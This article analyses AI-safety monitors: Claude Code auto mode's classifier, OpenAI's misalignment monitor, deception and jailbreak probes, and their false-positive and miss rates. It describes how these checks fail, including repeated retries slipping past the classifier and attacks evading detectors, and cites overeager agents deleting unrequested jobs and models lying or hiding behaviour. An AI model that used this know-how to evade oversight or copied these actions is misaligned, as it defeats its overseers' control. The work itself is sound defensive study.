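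It instructed Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message people sent and to flag harmful biological content. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff reported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | None |
| Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw out dangerous answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
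| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they did find a handful of conversations that were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

About 95% of the flags came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Many of these flags were probably right that the content was dangerous, since red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous biology, but wrong that it posed a threat. Filtering transcripts by who wrote them was therefore very effective, but it assumes that people with a legitimate reason to ask dangerous questions didn't also have a bad one. If none of the 30 red-teaming transcripts showed misuse, up to about 34 of the 378 still could have, at 95% confidence.

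Precision is no longer in doubt for the other 62, provided that the reviewers judged them correctly. The search raised about one flag per 110,000 exchanges, far fewer than the agent monitors, so it was possible to read them. Reading them can't show how many cases of misuse Sonnet 5 failed to flag. If its recall is r and there were D independent cases, the chance that it flagged none of them is (1 − r)^D. The table shows how many cases there could have been with at least a 5% chance that none was flagged.

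| Recall of the search | Cases of misuse still compatible with no confirmed case |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |

Assuming independence is again generous, because if one person had found a way of asking that Sonnet 5 classified as harmless, it would have missed all of that person's conversations. Planting synthetic cases of misuse among the transcripts and counting how many the model flagged would give an estimate of r, though, as usual, the cases might not be realistic.

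Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, while meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated contact over weeks. This argument does not depend on the search and seems better than the absence of confirmed cases. The company also concluded that the discovery made it more likely that there are other problems of this kind it does not know about.

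Another of Anthropic's searches had already missed a break-in to a real system. In July, the company went through about 141,000 logs of hacking tests and found three such break-ins, which it then made public. A fourth came to light only while staff were preparing the logs for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million session logs, had Claude examine 9.2 million high-risk ones closely, and found no further break-ins of comparable severity.

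## Claude Code's auto mode: a second check that cuts false blocks

Anthropic searched those logs after its agents had acted. Auto mode, a monitor in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, judges actions before they run and can block them without human review. Previously, Claude Code asked users to approve commands and file changes, and every request about a harmless command was in effect a false alarm. Users approved 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users who tired of the requests could turn off the permission checks.

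Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a compromise between constant permission requests and no checks. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

### Fixed rules, a fast check and a slow check

Fixed rules allow many actions without review by an AI model. These include actions that can't change the state of the computer, such as reading or searching files, and commands the user has approved in advance, unless the approval is so broad that it would let the agent run any code. Auto mode also allows edits inside the project folder, because people can review them in the project's version history.

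Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March. The classifier starts with a fast check that answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the fast check flags an action, a slow check reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Only the slow check can stop the action. It uses more computing power but runs only on flagged actions.

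Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager agents, which try to do what the user asked but go further than the user would approve of. In one case from the company's incident log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

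### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the fast check alone and then both checks together.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

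Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the fast check would block 850, and the slow check would then release about 810 of them. The slow check also released about one in nine of the overeager actions that the fast check had caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common overeager actions are. The slow check prevents nearly 800 false blocks for each additional overeager action it lets through if one action in 1,000 is overeager, and nearly 8,000 if one in 10,000 is.

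The miss rates are uncertain because they come from only 52 actions. A rate of 17% means nine misses, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The fast check's rate of 6.6% would be 3.4 misses, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Adding the slow check could only increase misses, since it can release actions but never block new ones. However, the size of the increase is estimated from a difference of only five or six actions.

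The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a classifier to recognize, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

The false-positive rate comes from a much larger sample, but Anthropic's report does not explain how the company established that the 10,000 actions were harmless. If the company assumed this because the actions came from ordinary work, some of the 40 blocks may have been correct, just as some of the flags on its internal traffic may have been. If eight blocks were correct, the false-positive rate would be about 0.3% instead of 0.4%. The bigger uncertainty is that the rate may differ outside Anthropic, where people ask for different things and work on different systems.

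### Judging whether the user agreed

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier treated the general request as permission for the specific act. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as covering a similar action later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

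Under the current rules, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, an approval must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the code branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough, and an approval normally covers only one action. This should reduce misses, but it will also block agents whose users did mean to give a broad approval.

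For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test of the classifier, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but left the target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk unclear. Among the 160 actions the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Because it blocked about 30% of each kind, a block in this test was almost no evidence that an action was dangerous. Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's figures, because they chose unusually difficult requests. With requests that vague, two people could also disagree about what the user had authorized, and so about which blocks were false positives.

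The classifier uses only part of the transcript to judge whether the user has consented to an action. In the March design, it received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other operations the agent tries to run. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they could not persuade the classifier to allow an action. It also removed the results of earlier commands, which can contain hostile text from outside. Without this information, if the agent tries to delete a job that the user never mentioned by number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

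When Anthropic also showed the classifier the agent's messages and the results of commands, it performed worse on the overeager actions, perhaps because the longer transcript was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for because it couldn't see the users' messages.

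Extra facts can help the classifier if they don't come from the agent. Claude Code itself now checks for unsaved work before a command that could destroy it, and gives the classifier the result. The classifier also gets information about whether a code upload's destination is public or private. Anthropic made changes of this kind after tests by Apollo Research, and the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The announcement does not give the effect on false blocks.

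Many false blocks occur because the classifier lacks information about a company's own systems. By default, only the project folder and the code repositories linked to it are trusted, so the classifier blocks an agent that writes to the team's cloud storage until someone lists that storage as trusted. Anthropic says pushing code to a user's own repositories is among the most common false positives, and recommends listing those repositories first. Each entry removes a source of false blocks but also makes auto mode less likely to stop an agent from sending the wrong data there.

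### What a false block costs

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task without trying to get around the block. Anthropic reports that a false block usually costs a single retry. That matters because false blocks are common over a long session, even at a rate of 0.4%. If a session contains 100 checked actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

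1 − 0.996^100 ≈ 33%

With 500 checked actions, it is about 87%. If every false block ended the session, an agent would seldom finish a long task.

False blocks probably cluster in certain sessions rather than occurring independently. An agent that needs an unlisted storage location will hit the same false block repeatedly, while an agent in a familiar project may never hit one. Fewer than 33% of such sessions would then have a false block, but those that did would have more of them. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, whether correct or false.

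OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Even if all seven denials were mistakes, they would make up about 1% of the reviewed actions, or 0.07% of all actions. Anthropic's 0.4% is harder to compare, because its report does not make clear whether Anthropic's own sample of 10,000 actions included ones that the fixed rules would have allowed anyway.

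Letting the agent try again is riskier when the block was correct. If an agent tries three different ways to do something it should not do, and each has an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 43%. Claude Code therefore pauses auto mode after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, and asks the user.

Independent false blocks would almost never trigger this limit. The chance that three given actions in a row are all blocked by mistake would be about one in 16 million, and 20 false blocks would take 5,000 checked actions on average. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest that the agent keeps trying something dangerous or that the classifier lacks some fact about the user's systems. A person can usually tell which, and auto mode resumes if they approve the action.

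This is also the best argument for the slow check. With the fast check alone, a session would reach 20 false blocks after about 235 checked actions on average, and the user would be back to answering requests. The retries themselves are a weaker argument, because each takes so little effort that 800 of them might well be worth accepting to catch one more dangerous action.

In March, if a run had no user to ask, Claude Code ended it when it reached the limit. According to the November documentation, the agent instead keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This prevents a string of false blocks from ending a long overnight job, but it also lets an agent that really is misbehaving keep trying.

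### People who approve everything

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after a long series of harmless ones. By August, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands were probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they did object to some things. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything a program can do.

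To measure the effect, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown.

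| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgment to auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

If the requests caused this decline, each one reduced the chance of stopping a later dangerous command by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. Clymer, Gekker and their colleagues had warned that false alarms could make people ignore real ones, and this is a rare measurement of that effect, at least for permission requests. But the requests may not be the cause, because testers who got through 50 of them may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not report how many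 there were or whether the timing of the dangerous command was random.

The study has other limits. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been more careless than a developer whose own database is at risk, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for auto mode to catch than an action that is dangerous only because the user did not authorize it.

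The most important omission is a false-positive rate, because a monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100% on this test. The 0.4% rate from March suggests that auto mode was far from blocking everything, but it comes from an earlier version and different actions. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and such changes often add false blocks.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This comparison is closer to real use, but users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions, auto mode's share would also look lower if the safety systems flagged its sessions more readily for trivial reasons.

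Anthropic had a commercial interest in all of these results. It published them in the announcement that made auto mode the default, alongside a claim that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code submissions. Its newest models are also more useful to customers if agents can work for hours without interruption. This is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest bias to explain. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) similarly accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to hostile instructions.

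None of this compares auto mode with a person carefully reading every command. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching from that kind of review to auto mode was arguably a step backward. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Stopping the whole conversation

OpenAI also runs a monitor that can take the more drastic step of stopping an entire conversation. *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains that the monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works. It looks for signs that the agent has misinterpreted its instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The guide warns that the monitor may flag legitimate activity, and that a flag does not establish that the agent did anything wrong.

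A false positive disrupts work much more here than in auto mode. Software that uses OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) has no general way to resume a stopped conversation. Claude Code encourages its agent to try another way at once, but OpenAI tells developers not to retry the blocked work automatically. Someone has to compare what the agent did with what the user wanted, and then probably start again.

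A monitor that ends the conversation whenever it flags an action needs a far lower false-positive rate than auto mode's 0.4% per action. At that rate, it would end about a third of harmless tasks with 100 checked actions. To end only 1% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.01%. OpenAI's guide does not give a false-positive rate.

Stopping the whole conversation makes more sense when the agent itself is the problem, because an agent that has seriously misunderstood its instructions may do no better on its next attempt. The monitor also runs alongside the agent instead of making it wait, so a harmful action may already have finished by the time the monitor flags it. Stopping the conversation can then only prevent further harmful actions.

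OpenAI has made some of these stops less disruptive. Its *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that the system sometimes only pauses a conversation. The user can then read the findings and, where the option is available, let the agent continue if its actions were safe. The monitor stays on and can pause the conversation again. On mobile devices, and for customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, the company sometimes can't provide a detailed explanation, and the conversation then ends for good, even if the flag was a mistake. For some API requests, the monitor only alerts the developer and the agent keeps working.

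## Probes and anomaly detectors: alarm levels that fail when normal activity changes

Auto mode and OpenAI's monitors check what an agent writes and does. A probe computes a score from a model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it works. The model produces these numbers anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Its weak point is the alarm level, which developers set using a sample of harmless text and which can fail when people start using the model for something else.

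### Training a probe for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published a widely studied deception probe in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how this kind of probe works. The researchers feed the model a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's own reply. They do this twice, once after telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They leave out the end of the statement so that the probe can't learn from whether it is true.

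For each token of the reply, they record the activations x at one layer of the model. They then fit a set of weights w that best separates the two instructions. The score of a new reply with n tokens is an average:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Apollo scored ordinary conversations from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and set the probe's alarm level so that 1% of them exceeded it. Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at that level.

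Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code pooled the tokens from all the conversations and set the alarm level at the score that 1% of tokens exceeded, when it should have averaged the scores within each conversation first. Correcting the calculation lowered recall on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. Since recall fell, the correction must have raised the alarm level, so the original level had probably been flagging more than 1% of ordinary conversations.

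### What the probe has learned

The two instructions differ in more than deception, and a probe may learn one of the other differences. Natarajan and colleagues report that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the Apollo researchers noted that their probe partly depends on whether a scenario is related to deception. If so, a user who wants help with a crime novel could set it off.

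*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception, and each failed at least one of three tests for misleading cues. In one test, the model must add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the bracket instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that detects obedience instead of honesty will flag the correct answer.

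Moving the alarm level can't fix a probe that ranks answers in the wrong order. Researchers measure ranking by the AUC, the chance that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random honest one. Random scoring would give 0.5. On a small Google model, Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689 over ten test sets. It got 0.374 on a set where models are under pressure to lie about facts they know, so honest answers usually scored higher than lies. Using the best training instructions for each set raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose those instructions after seeing the results.

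People also disagree about which answers are deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a test in which the model plays a secret service agent who could hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. If the model was knowingly writing fiction, an alarm would be a false positive. Von Klinski and colleagues count role-played falsehoods as lies because such falsehoods can mislead users as much as other lies.

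A low false-positive rate is impossible to measure when the labels are doubtful. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the labels in one set of tests, and its results differed from the original labels for 13% of the answers marked honest. Some of those differences may be the model's errors, but nobody can confirm a 1% false-positive rate with labels this uncertain.

### The same alarm level on new text

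Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. They set a linear probe's alarm level to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real users, its false-positive rate rose to 12–20%, depending on which of four models it monitored. They had used only 200 prompts to set the alarm level, but chance error from a sample that small would explain a rate of only about 9%.

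*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports a larger jump in false positives. An alarm level meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged 27% to 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a collection designed to test for exaggerated caution.

The Apollo probe's alarm level also seems to transfer badly. Cooney and colleagues tested the probe on models they had trained to hide a behavior and deny it when asked. Its median AUC was 0.75, so it usually scored lies above honest answers. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its recall and the share of honest answers it did not flag, was 0.52, barely better than chance. The misplaced alarm level lost much of the information in the ranking.

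Google DeepMind encountered this problem with Gemini probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. How a probe combined its readings of individual tokens greatly affected its performance.

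| How the probe combines its readings | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Highest point of a running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximum readings | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

A probe that looks for a maximum has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer prompt, just as a monitor does in a longer transcript. If a prompt is as long as 100 short ones, and each stretch has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 63%. Averaging over the whole prompt avoids this problem but misses a short attack surrounded by harmless code. The researchers chose the design in the last row, which averages over just enough tokens to smooth out single high readings.

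The chosen probe still raises false alarms much more often for some users than for others. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of legitimate cybersecurity questions. If such questions make up 1% of traffic, the overall false-alarm rate is about 0.8%. At a security company where they make up 20%, it would be 1.9%. The difference was partly deliberate, because the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a security question when they set the alarm level.

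### Learning what is normal

A probe needs examples of the danger, or at least something like it, but an anomaly detector needs only a record of normal activity. The detector scores how far each new case is from normal and flags cases beyond a cutoff.

Suppose a detector counts the files an agent opens during a task. Normally the average is 20, with a standard deviation of 5 and a bell-shaped distribution, so a cutoff of 31.6 files flags 1% of tasks. Then the company gives its agents a new search tool, and the average rises to 25. The same cutoff now flags about 9% of tasks, although nothing dangerous has happened. A different kind of task or a new team of users could have the same effect. The detector will also usually miss an agent that steals a password by opening one extra file.

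A stricter cutoff produces fewer false alarms, but a given change in normal activity multiplies them by a larger factor. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in the average.

| Harmless cases flagged before the change | After the change | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 9 times |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 18 times |
| 0.005% | 0.19% | 38 times |

The last row starts from the highest false-flag rate that a team can handle if it reviews fifty transcripts per million. After the change, the team would have about 1,900 false flags per million transcripts to read. Real scores rarely follow a bell curve so far from the average, so the exact figures would differ.

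Computer security has long had this problem. In 1999, Stefan Axelsson argued that false alarms are the limiting factor in detecting break-ins, because break-ins are so rare among the events a computer records.

MTK, one of the jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, uses an anomaly detector. It compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. At each layer of the model, it counts how many malicious examples are closer to the prompt than the nearest harmless ones. It then uses an Isolation Forest, a standard method that measures how easily random cuts separate one case from the rest, to flag prompts whose pattern across the layers is unusual. The alarm level was meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, but MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users.

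MTK can also make an unusual harmful prompt look safer than a harmless one. One kind of attack adds a strange string of text to a harmful request. On three of the four models, these prompts had fewer malicious neighbors than harmless prompts did. After the researchers reset the alarm level using real users' prompts, MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks on Llama 2, 2.6% on Vicuna and 0.2% on Llama 3. On Llama 2, it would have caught all of them at a false-positive rate of 7.6% instead of 5.4%.

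### Scores too coarse to separate cases

Some monitors have no suitable alarm level because they give the top score to too many harmless cases. If 3% of harmless cases score 10 out of 10, any cutoff that can trigger an alarm will have a false-positive rate of at least 3%.

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on prompt injection, in which an agent reads text containing hostile instructions. Two of the monitors could not reach false-positive rates below 63% and 86%, respectively. In the harmless runs, the agent had read the hostile instructions and ignored them, but these monitors rated how harmful the conversation was instead of what the agent did. Another monitor, which was given the same conversations but rated only the agent's actions, caught 99.7% of the attacks within the 10% limit on false positives.

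With most of the models Pramod and colleagues tried, even the monitors that rated actions wrongly flagged 28% to 48% of runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

Averaging several scores can reduce false positives. Pramod and colleagues ran most monitors five times on each message and used the mean, so a message gets a 10 only if all five runs give it a 10. If each run has an independent 50% chance of giving a 10, the average will be 10 only about 3% of the time. But averaging doesn't help if the monitor makes the same mistake on every run.

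Finer scores can run into the same limit. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested a prompt-injection detector whose scores go up to 1.0. The detector scored many harmless documents of new kinds so high that the cutoff had to be 1.0 to limit false positives to 1%. At that cutoff, it missed 98.3% of attacks in one test set and 99.3% in another.

A benchmark can hide these problems by reporting precision or F1, which combines precision and recall:

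F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Like precision, F1 depends on the base rate, which the benchmark's builders choose. Pramod and colleagues don't use F1 because the base rate differs between their tests. The main set of split-up requests has about equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs, while the injection tests have two harmful runs for every harmless one.

F1 can rank the wrong monitor higher when harmful cases are rarer in use than in the benchmark. Suppose monitor A has 95% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, while monitor B has 80% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate. If half the cases are harmful, A scores 0.93 and B 0.89. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, A scores 0.02 and B 0.24. A company that chose A for its higher benchmark score would get 20 times as many false alarms as it would with B.

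### Resetting the alarm level

When normal activity shifts, the alarm level can be reset using fresh harmless traffic. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, this brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%. Resetting would do this for any detector, even one that gives random scores, because the new level is chosen so that 5% of similar harmless cases exceed it. Recall is therefore a more useful way to compare detectors. At the same 5% false-positive rate, one of the probes caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts and another caught 50.7%.

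Resetting the alarm level usually makes a detector miss more attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the linear probe's alarm level using real users' prompts, its average recall over twelve kinds of attack fell from 95% to 71% on Llama 2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. With false positives limited to 1%, no detector that read a model's internal activity had an average recall above 42%.

Fresh traffic may also contain the dangerous activity that the monitor is meant to catch. Suppose a company resets its alarm level to flag the top 100 of 10,000 recent runs, or 1%. If 150 of the 10,000 are part of an unnoticed attack and have the highest scores, the new level will let 50 of them pass. Someone has to check the runs near the top before the company treats them as normal, and those runs are the hardest to judge.

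Updating the detector's examples along with its alarm level has side effects too. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious examples with ones resembling the attack it had missed. On Llama 3, recall for that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average recall for the other eleven kinds of attack fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, average recall for the other kinds fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and recall for the targeted attack also fell.

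### Combining detectors

One detector can catch attacks that another misses. The attack that MTK missed contains very improbable text, and a simple check for such text caught every instance on three of the four models with the false-positive limit at 1%. On those three models, the same check caught only 12% to 17% of attacks on average, because most jailbreaks use fluent language.

If either detector can raise the alarm, the pair catches everything that either one catches, but it also raises the false alarms of both. Two detectors with independent 1% false-positive rates would together flag about 2% of harmless cases. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each would need a stricter alarm level and would miss more attacks. If both must agree, the rate falls to 0.01%, but the pair misses any attack that only one of them detects. On Llama 3, the linear probe caught none of the attacks with improbable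 text, so requiring it to agree would have canceled every alarm the simpler check raised on them.

Kramár and colleagues use a probe that allows prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either detector alone, though the difference was within wide error margins. The language model can't correct the probe's mistakes on prompts with low or high scores. The probe alone missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and those with low scores never reach the language model.

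### Ranking the alarms

Operators can also leave the alarms as they are and change the order in which people read them. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms were false in four combinations of monitor and test set. True and false alarms had such similar scores that no cutoff could separate them cleanly.

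Their method learns from a small set of runs that people have confirmed as safe and a large set of unlabeled alarms. The confirmed runs never set off the monitor, so they may look quite different from false alarms. The method therefore adjusts the safe examples to look more like runs that trigger alarms. It also avoids treating every unlabeled alarm as dangerous during training. Several models then rank the alarms, and a final model learns from their median ranking and puts the most likely false alarms first.

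When people read the first 5% of the list, they found 33.3% more false alarms than with the best competing method. The four settings had only 510 alarms, so 5% is about 25 and the improvement is a few alarms.

The method could help a team find and fix common causes of false alarms, but this test provides little evidence that it can find rare dangers. If one alarm in 1,000 is real, almost any 5% of the list will consist entirely of false alarms. A team looking for danger would start at the other end of the list, so the real alarm needs to rank near there. A dangerous run that closely resembles routine work could instead rank among the likeliest false alarms. The method itself doesn't cancel any alarms, but if the team automatically dismissed those, nobody would read that run.

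A team can also get through more alarms if each takes less time to check. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built software that gathers the relevant parts of an agent's record and links them to the original files and messages. In most settings, the software made eight AI models better at finding decisions that a user should check and the evidence for them. The links let a reviewer dismiss a false alarm without reading the whole record. But if the software leaves out the step that caused the harm, a reviewer who reads only the extract may dismiss a correct flag.
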